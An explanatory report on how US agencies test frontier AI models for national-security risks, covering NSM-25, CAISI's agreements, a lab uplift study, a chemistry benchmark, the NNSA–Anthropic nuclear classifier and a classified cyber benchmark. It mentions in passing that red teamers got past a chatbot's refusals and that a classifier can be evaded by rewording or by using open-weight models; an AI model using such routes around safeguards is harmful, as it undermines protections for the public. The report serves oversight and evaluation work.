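The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to develop new tests together, assess risks jointly and take part in red teaming, which means trying to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to a NIST update that did not name the new ones.

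The list of members shows who could contribute classified information, but not who has done so. Only three of the ten laboratories are weapons laboratories. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its generative AI programme (PNNL, 2024). Both could help design a good test without needing classified information.

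Differences in clearance also limit what a taskforce can discuss. If the NSA knows of an unpublished flaw that a model has just rediscovered, its representative can't mention it in front of a medical researcher who has no need to know. The representative can raise it in a smaller meeting, if CAISI has someone cleared to attend, or propose a change to the test without giving the reason. Each agency also decides how much of its specialists' time to give, and may have more urgent work for those specialists.

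### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

NIST created TRAINS to help carry out a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, known as NSM-25. The text, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, assigned unclassified and classified tests to different bodies:

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI | NSA |
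| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy, mainly the NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly the NNSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | A Department of Energy pilot, with threat information from Homeland Security |
| Models acting on their own | CAISI | No agency named |

All testing of developers' models was voluntary. CAISI was to be the main contact for developers throughout, including when another agency found a dangerous capability.

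A classified test needs its own network because typing a secret question into a commercial chatbot would send the secret to the developer. The agency has to copy the model onto government computers, where it can ask questions based on classified information and grade the answers against what its specialists know. The results stay on the network until an official prepares a sanitised version, with enough removed that it can be shared with people who lack clearance.

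The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The NNSA was to build facilities where it could use Restricted Data and classified threat information, and to develop the technical and legal means to move companies' models into them. It was to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at an appropriate classification level. It would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training to bring out its abilities.

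Officials moved more cautiously on chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI first had to write a plan for future classified tests, including how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Research into whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous can look much like research into creating such a pathogen, and the United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty. Homeland Security would also help interpret the test results.

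The weak point was getting the results back to CAISI. Agencies had to share their findings with it within 30 days, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information." A full report to a cleared member of CAISI's staff would satisfy this requirement, but so might a one-line summary, if the agency decided nobody at CAISI needed to know the rest. CAISI would then have to warn a developer about a danger it could not explain.

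The deadlines for building these facilities and running the first tests began in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. The memorandum stayed in force under him for over a year, but its text shows only what the agencies were told to build.

### The agreements of May 2026

Developers still had to supply the models. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier agreements, which brings the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

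Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses every question about a weapon would score zero on a test, even if it were capable of answering them all. Determined attackers can often get past the refusals. The UK institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, The New York Times reported. Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much it could help someone who had defeated them, but overstates the danger from people who can't.

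NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which means that such tests are possible. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be" tested there. NIST's announcement does not support that reading, and it reports no result from a classified test.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't say how many, if any, took place on classified networks. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A specialist from the NSA or a weapons laboratory could therefore improve an unclassified test without using a classified network.

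When a test takes place on a classified network, the developer has to accept the result largely on trust. It may learn that its model is dangerous without learning which question the model answered or whether the answer was correct. Without those details, engineers can't reproduce the failure, which makes it hard to fix. If they change the model before release, the result may no longer apply to the public version.

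### What replaced the memorandum

A month later President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, replaced NSM-25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

The new memorandum is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should acquire, use and secure AI. It gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to write standard methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels", for review before any publication. The public text does not mention CAISI or the Department of Commerce, and it does not assign anyone to test whether commercial models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

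A classified annex, due by early September, may assign that work, but only people with access to the annex could know. The old memorandum told developers and the public which agency was responsible for each risk, even though the classified tests were secret.

Under NSPM-11, defence, energy and intelligence officials must also form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red teaming and help with vetting staff. An agency could therefore give a developer useful secrets directly, and CAISI might never see them.

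The unclassified side weakened at about the same time. White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments and take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to people quoted in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The NSA, meanwhile, took a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). By November CAISI had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

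NIST set up TRAINS to carry out NSM-25, but TRAINS may well continue without the memorandum because agencies can cooperate without a presidential order. However, NSM-25 no longer requires the agencies to send CAISI their results within 30 days.

### Laboratory experiments

Written tests measure how well a model answers questions, but finding out whether it helps people do difficult hands-on work requires a laboratory study with human participants. A national laboratory can provide equipment, safety procedures and specialists who know which tasks beginners usually get wrong. In principle, its staff could also use classified knowledge to choose a harmless task that resembles the step where real weapons programmes failed.

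The best-documented example is a study by Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI. Los Alamos announced in July 2024 that the study would test whether GPT-4o, a model that accepts speech and images, helped experts carry out standard laboratory tasks. OpenAI explained that describing a procedure is much easier than performing it correctly with real samples. It also thought a user who was stuck could point a camera at the equipment and ask for help.

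In early trials, volunteers were distracted by the assistant, which watched and spoke to them, and mostly fell back on written instructions. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers then switched to text alone and to o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems before it answers.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe the final version in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use o1. Everyone had to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, with each day's work depending on the previous day's, and each person could make two attempts.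 A chemical analysis then tested for proinsulin.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed all three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance could easily have produced the apparently large difference on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. Of the 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, 66 put at least three of those four people in the o1 group, so the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI was 26%. By the end of the second attempt, the groups differed by one person.

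Romero-Severson and colleagues call their work a pilot. They conclude that the results are consistent with AI improving people's skills, but that measuring the size of the effect would take more participants. Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), came out five months earlier and is more confident. It presents the findings as showing ways in which AI can improve novices' skills.

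The task was also too easy to reveal much. Most of the people without AI eventually managed it, partly because experts gave hints to anyone who was stuck. The researchers mostly had in mind an attacker working alone, who would have no expert to ask. They recommend making future tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or wrongly labelled samples.

They also suggest an unusual rule for the size of a study, which is that the number of people in the group with AI should be about one divided by the chance that the attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group would need at least 100 people. A group of five would suit an attacker with a 20% chance of giving up, but governments worry most about more determined attackers.

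The researchers mention no classified input, although one of them works in Los Alamos's National Security AI Office. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds, and OpenAI provided access to its models. No AI institute is listed as a funder or author, so anything CAISI learned beyond the published paper would have come through its informal contacts or through TRAINS.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a much larger trial, run outside government, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half of them could use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the main measure, which was completing all the core tasks, though the results leaned towards the group with AI. The trial,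 which did not need a weapons laboratory, gives better evidence than the Los Alamos pilot about whether those models help novices.

Such a laboratory could help choose a better task, but this is hard to do in public. If Los Alamos knew that most biological weapons programmes had failed at one particular step, and published a study of a harmless procedure resembling it, readers could work out which step it was. The study could stay classified, but then other scientists couldn't find its mistakes. Such studies are also slow. Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody could run such an experiment for every new model.

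### A chemistry test built with a company

CAISI can get results faster by asking for a written test. In February 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions, each of which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

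Scale ran about 30 models on the test. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. They were worse at judging how dangerous a question was than at chemistry, and their ratings often differed from the experts'. Even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

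Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That choice could reflect classified information about what some group is trying to make, but it could equally reflect a well-known gap in the available tests or which officials had time to help. FedScoop reports no other possible contribution from secret sources, and a company could have found the pattern in the refusals without them.

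### Has classified knowledge changed a public finding?

No public result from these four routes appears to show that classified knowledge has changed an assessment of a model's risk. Convincing evidence would resemble the DES case, in which people outside the agencies could eventually compare the public analysis with the secret one. For example, an institute might report that it had considered a model low-risk until it saw an agency's information, or an agency might report a model's scores on public and classified question sets and show that they led to different conclusions. The NNSA's nuclear red teaming with Anthropic comes closest, since it led to a working safeguard.

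The lack of examples does not show that the knowledge makes no difference, because an agency that changed a finding would often have to keep the change secret. Suppose there is an even chance that classified knowledge has changed at least one finding, and a 10% chance that the public would hear about it if so. Having heard nothing, an outsider should lower the estimate only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47, or 47%.

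If the public would hear about such a change 80% of the time, the same lack of news would lower the estimate to 17%. How much outsiders can conclude therefore depends mostly on how willing agencies are to publish sanitised results. Since June 2026, with CAISI's reports halted, American agencies have given outsiders less information.

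## The nuclear classifier built by the NNSA and Anthropic

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The software sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and concerning, much as a spam filter sorts email. The word "classifier" refers to this sorting and not to classified information, although secret knowledge did help shape the software. No other public example shows in as much detail how a secret test led to a safeguard on a commercial product.

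### Why a company cannot easily test this risk itself

To test on their own whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, Anthropic's engineers would need questions about the steps where real weapons programmes get stuck, and the correct answers. Published physics would provide some of this, but the details that separate a working design from one that only looks plausible are Restricted Data. The engineers cannot look those details up, and the "no comment" rule could stop a weapons scientist from marking Claude's answers.

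A successful test could also create legal problems. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. Engineers who pressed Claude until it produced a good design might likewise end up with a document they could not lawfully share, and clearer proof of the danger could put them at greater legal risk.

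Anthropic leaves this testing to the NNSA. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, it wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests.)

### From a Top Secret cloud to a list that Anthropic could read

In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA staff had been red teaming Claude in a top secret environment since April. Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before. The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the pilot was to run until February 2025, which gave them time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's system cards date its formal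 partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, perhaps because the two sides signed an agreement before testing began.

The tests therefore began about six months before President Biden signed the memorandum requiring agencies to run them. A developer may learn little from such a test. For example, the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

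After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators based on that work. These are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told WIRED that the list was controlled but not classified, so the company's technical staff could work with it. Anthropic has not published the list.

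A list like this can reveal secrets even if each item looks harmless. In the invented example of a group that wants to cut off a town's water, officials might know that one make of pump has an undisclosed weakness. Telling a developer to watch for questions about that make would give the weakness away. Listing all 20 makes would hide the important one but also flag engineers who ask about the other 19. Vaguer indicators reveal less but flag more harmless conversations. Nobody outside the project can tell how much accuracy, if any, the NNSA gave up to protect its secrets.

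### How the partners tested it

Both partners had something to hide from the other. The NNSA had its classified findings, and Anthropic had its users' conversations. They got around this with synthetic prompts, which are test messages written for the purpose and not taken from users. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The NNSA supplied the indicators and some example prompts.
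2. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
4. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
6. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

The NNSA's specialists could correct the classifier's mistakes without explaining the secret reasons behind a label or reading real users' conversations.

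FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the preliminary test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, the figure given as 96% in headlines.

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply a number. Every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

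1 − 0.052*c* = 0.962, so *c* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 = 0.73

In a test of 300 prompts, that gives approximately:

| | Number of prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 220 | 209 | 11 |
| Harmless | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The 96% figure depends on this mixture, so it would not hold for real traffic. If only one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. Detection and false-alarm rates are more informative, but people easily confuse them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction because it first said that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, when the classifier had actually missed 5.2% of the harmful ones.

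### What 80 harmless prompts can establish

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. If it wrongly flags a fraction *r* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of *n* such prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *r* could be before that chance falls below 5%. For 80 prompts the answer is about 3.7%, since 0.963⁸⁰ is roughly 0.05.

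| Harmless prompts, all passed | Highest false-alarm rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if half of the 300 prompts had been harmless, the results would have been consistent with a false-positive rate just under 2%. The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so because there were more concerning prompts. With about 220 of them, the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%.

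These ranges reflect only the element of chance in which prompts the test included. They depend on a bigger assumption, that the prompts resemble what people really type. A synthetic prompt is usually clear because its author decided beforehand whether it was concerning. Real prompts can be harder to classify, since the user might be a novelist, a student with a badly worded question, or someone hiding a dangerous request inside a harmless one.

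Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing, and it does not say whether the final scores came from new prompts. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If it used the same prompts for both, the scores would overstate how well the classifier works on prompts it has not seen.

### Why most alarms may be false

A small false-alarm rate matters a great deal when a classifier is looking for something rare. For example, using invented figures, if 10 of a million conversations are concerning, a classifier that detects 95% of concerning conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 concerning ones.

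- Concerning conversations flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

About 5,000 people would be flagged for nothing, and only about one flag in 500 would be right. Better detection would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 10 would still bury them among the same 5,000. Fewer false alarms would help a lot:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
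|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

By the 5% standard, Anthropic's test narrowly rules out the top row but is compatible with the other three.

False alarms are probably rarer than the upper rows suggest. The harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, since the classifier has to tell a physics student from a bomb-maker, and it should make fewer mistakes on unrelated conversations. If only 1,000 of the million conversations mention anything nuclear, and all the false alarms come from those, a 4% rate produces 40 false alarms, and about one flag in five would be right. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare but has not published a number, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer.

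### What happened with real users

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had added the classifier to its monitoring as an experiment, covering an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. Coverage limits detection as much as accuracy does. If the classifier screened one conversation in five and caught 95% of the concerning ones it screened, it would catch 19% of all concerning conversations.

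Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic prompts. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic addressed this with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that context, the system identified the exchanges as harmless discussion of current affairs.

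A second review step can make a classifier useful even if it raises too many false alarms. If the review clears 99% of the 5,000 false alarms in the invented example and keeps 90% of the correct flags, about 50 false alarms and 8.6 correct flags remain, so roughly one flag in seven is correct. The review also lowers overall detection from 95% to about 86%.

The classifier also caught messages from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red teamers had not written their prompts for it. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed. It also described no case of a real user attempting to develop a weapon. That could mean no such user appeared in the monitored traffic, the classifier missed them, or Anthropic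 preferred not to discuss them.

Missed cases are the hardest thing to measure after deployment, because nobody knows which unflagged conversations should have been flagged. A user who finds a wording that escapes notice once can keep using it, so one miss makes another more likely. Two misses in a row may therefore be more common than the 1 in 370 expected if each concerning conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping notice.

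### Was there a danger to guard against?

Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA's testers found, so outsiders do not know whether Claude could have helped anyone. The classifier's existence does not answer that question, because Anthropic could have built the same one whether the testers had found something alarming or nothing at all.

WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) gathered the main objections to the classifier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that a model never trained on sensitive nuclear material probably had little to reveal. If the testers found little, that might show only that Claude lacked the knowledge, not that their questions had covered the danger. She thought such an inconclusive result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, was a poor basis for a safeguard. She also saw no scientific support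 for the idea that Anthropic's models would develop nuclear capabilities without further training.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. He did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but he thought caution was sensible because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to say more about the threat model it had in mind.

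Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier is an example. This is a reasonable defence of building the classifier early, but it does not establish what Claude could do at the time. The NNSA pointed to its expertise in nuclear security. A year earlier Wendin Smith, one of its senior officials, had told Axios there was a national security need to test whether AI could generate outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". That is a reason to run the tests, but it is not evidence of what they found.

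Khlaaf's argument is strongest for facts that exist only in classified documents. A model trained on public text cannot repeat a measurement that nobody published. The argument is weaker for knowledge that someone can assemble or rediscover. Phillips worked from public sources, and the government still classified what he wrote. Biham and Shamir found the method of attack described in IBM's secret notes on DES without access to those notes. These cases show that keeping secrets out of the training data is not enough to rule out a model doing something similar, particularly a later model, though they don't show that Claude 3 Sonnet could have done so in 2024.

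A model that was good at weapons physics might add little to the danger, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to obtain and a chatbot cannot supply either. Suppose a group has one chance in 1,000 of getting the material and then a 20% chance of turning it into a weapon. If AI doubled the chance of building the weapon to 40%, the group's overall chance would rise from one in 5,000 to one in 2,500. The increase is tiny in absolute terms, but officials might still care about it because a nuclear explosion would be so destructive. A state that already had the material would probably have its own physicists, so it might gain less from AI.

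Specialists at the NNSA can replace these invented figures with better ones, and may have done so, but outsiders can only argue about which step is hardest in general.

The same 2025 system card contains much more detail about biological weapons. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic wrote that it would accept the risk if AI multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and would see significant additional risk if AI multiplied them by five. Some biological results stayed private, but Anthropic published enough for a critic to object that the groups had only 8 to 10 members, or that 2.8 is too generous. The nuclear section is a single paragraph about the partnership, with no score, threshold or conclusion.

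### Other developers and later models

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the approach and planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced doing so, though some may use the indicators without disclosing it or have their own arrangements with the Energy Department.

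Wide adoption matters because if only one developer monitors nuclear conversations, a careful adversary will use a rival's model. Adversaries can also easily avoid this kind of classifier by using open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers without it.

Anthropic's later system cards add almost nothing about the tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, repeats the earlier paragraph nearly word for word. Anthropic still ran no nuclear tests of its own and published no results from the NNSA's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, kept a heading for radiological and nuclear risks, but the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no such heading in its table of contents.

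The most likely explanation is a change in Anthropic's policy. Its system cards used to report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, as its Responsible Scaling Policy then required. The new version of that policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes, and the Opus 5 card is divided the same way. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 less extensively than some other models because it did not consider Opus 5 its most capable model. The missing heading does not show that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude.

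The partnership faced a more direct threat in late February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that most agencies were to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to phase the technology out. In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

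The order was about using Claude rather than testing it for danger, but the NNSA has to run a model to red team it. Neither side has published the outcome of the review. In a separate announcement about working with the Energy Department, Anthropic listed the classifier among "past projects", which may mean only that development was finished.

Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it needs the NNSA's help to keep the indicators up to date. The NNSA based its list of indicators on about a year of tests that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a newer model might help with a step that the tested models could not manage. If the list left out that step, Anthropic could not lawfully discover the gap from classified information, and its synthetic prompts would probably not reveal it either, because they came from the NNSA's earlier examples.

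## The classified cyber benchmark of 2026

In June 2026 the American government decided to keep its test for cyberattacks secret, whereas the NNSA had reduced its secret nuclear tests to a list that Anthropic's engineers could read. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required officials to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score and compare models. A model that passes a threshold on this benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model".

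The rest of the order is mostly about protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from attack. It does not deal with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### An invented developer goes through the process

Three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the benchmark and design a voluntary programme around it. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The order required them to consult NIST's director, among others, but does not mention CAISI.

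Suppose a company called Larkfield has nearly finished training a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If it joins the programme, this is what happens:

1. Larkfield asks the government whether its model qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. Larkfield may never see the tasks or learn the threshold.
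3. If the answer is yes, Larkfield gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. Larkfield and officials choose those partners together. They might pick a bank, a hospital group and a water utility, which would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
5. Larkfield releases the model to the public when it likes.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Larkfield planned to give it to partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. That would have moved Larkfield's start date to 1 December 2026. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has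 advised the White House on AI, secured the shorter period. He also kept the programme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

Larkfield can refuse at any step. Officials may not use this part of the order to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order also sets no pass mark and gives the NSA's testers no power to stop the model's release, even if it alarms them. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president could not go further without Congress. He saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing a company to hand over a model.

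Larkfield has less choice about the label. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, and quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Once a model is on sale, the NSA could test it without asking, as any other customer could. The label would impose no legal duty on Larkfield, but customers who heard about it might worry, and the company would have little to tell them. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Larkfield could not rely on it to challenge the decision.

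The wording doesn't make clear who labels individual models. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director just after mentioning the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, labelling each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. That reading is probably right, since otherwise nobody in particular would have to answer Larkfield's question.

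Officials are also to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) assumes that the NSA's director decides what is appropriate, but the text assigns the sharing to the three departments that build the benchmark. Larkfield might get a full report, only a yes or no, or nothing.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

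The halt to CAISI's model assessments, reported about a week after the signing, was to last while the government implemented the order. People quoted in the Hindustan Times named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials behind it. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

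Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He particularly praised its reports on Chinese models for warning American businesses about security weaknesses.

The halt was either temporary or incomplete. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and the results came out on 17 July. A preliminary report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed later that month.

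Officials have not explained these exceptions. They may find it useful to publish evidence that American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but awkward to publish evidence that an American model is dangerous. Or they may have seen less reason to keep results for open-weight models secret, since anyone can download and test those models.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The story, which ABC News also ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is broadly right about model assessments, but the centre has published other things. In October Scale AI published the chemistry test it had developed with the centre. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

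In late November the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news. As of December 2026, CAISI publishes guidance but does not appear to have published an assessment of any model since July, or one devoted to an American model since the order.

In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. CAISI still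 has some role in the new testing programme, so the NSA may not be the only agency that examines Larkfield's model.

### A framework for participants only

The White House finished designing the voluntary programme, which it calls a framework, by the 1 August deadline, but then declined to publish it. The benchmark and its threshold are classified but the framework is not, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted, and observers had expected to read it. An official said the White House did not have to take unclassified documents and "broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

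White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three and Meta had not yet seen any details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to join the programme without having read its terms.

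Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source (users cannot download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

Under the order, by contrast, a model qualifies by its cyber capabilities alone. "State-of-the-art" could mean a standard that changes with the best current model. Suppose the best model scores 60 on a cyber test, and any model within 10 points of it counts as state-of-the-art. Larkfield's model, which scores 55, is covered. If a rival then scores 70, Larkfield's model is no longer covered, although it is as useful to an attacker as before. A fixed threshold of 50 would still cover it.

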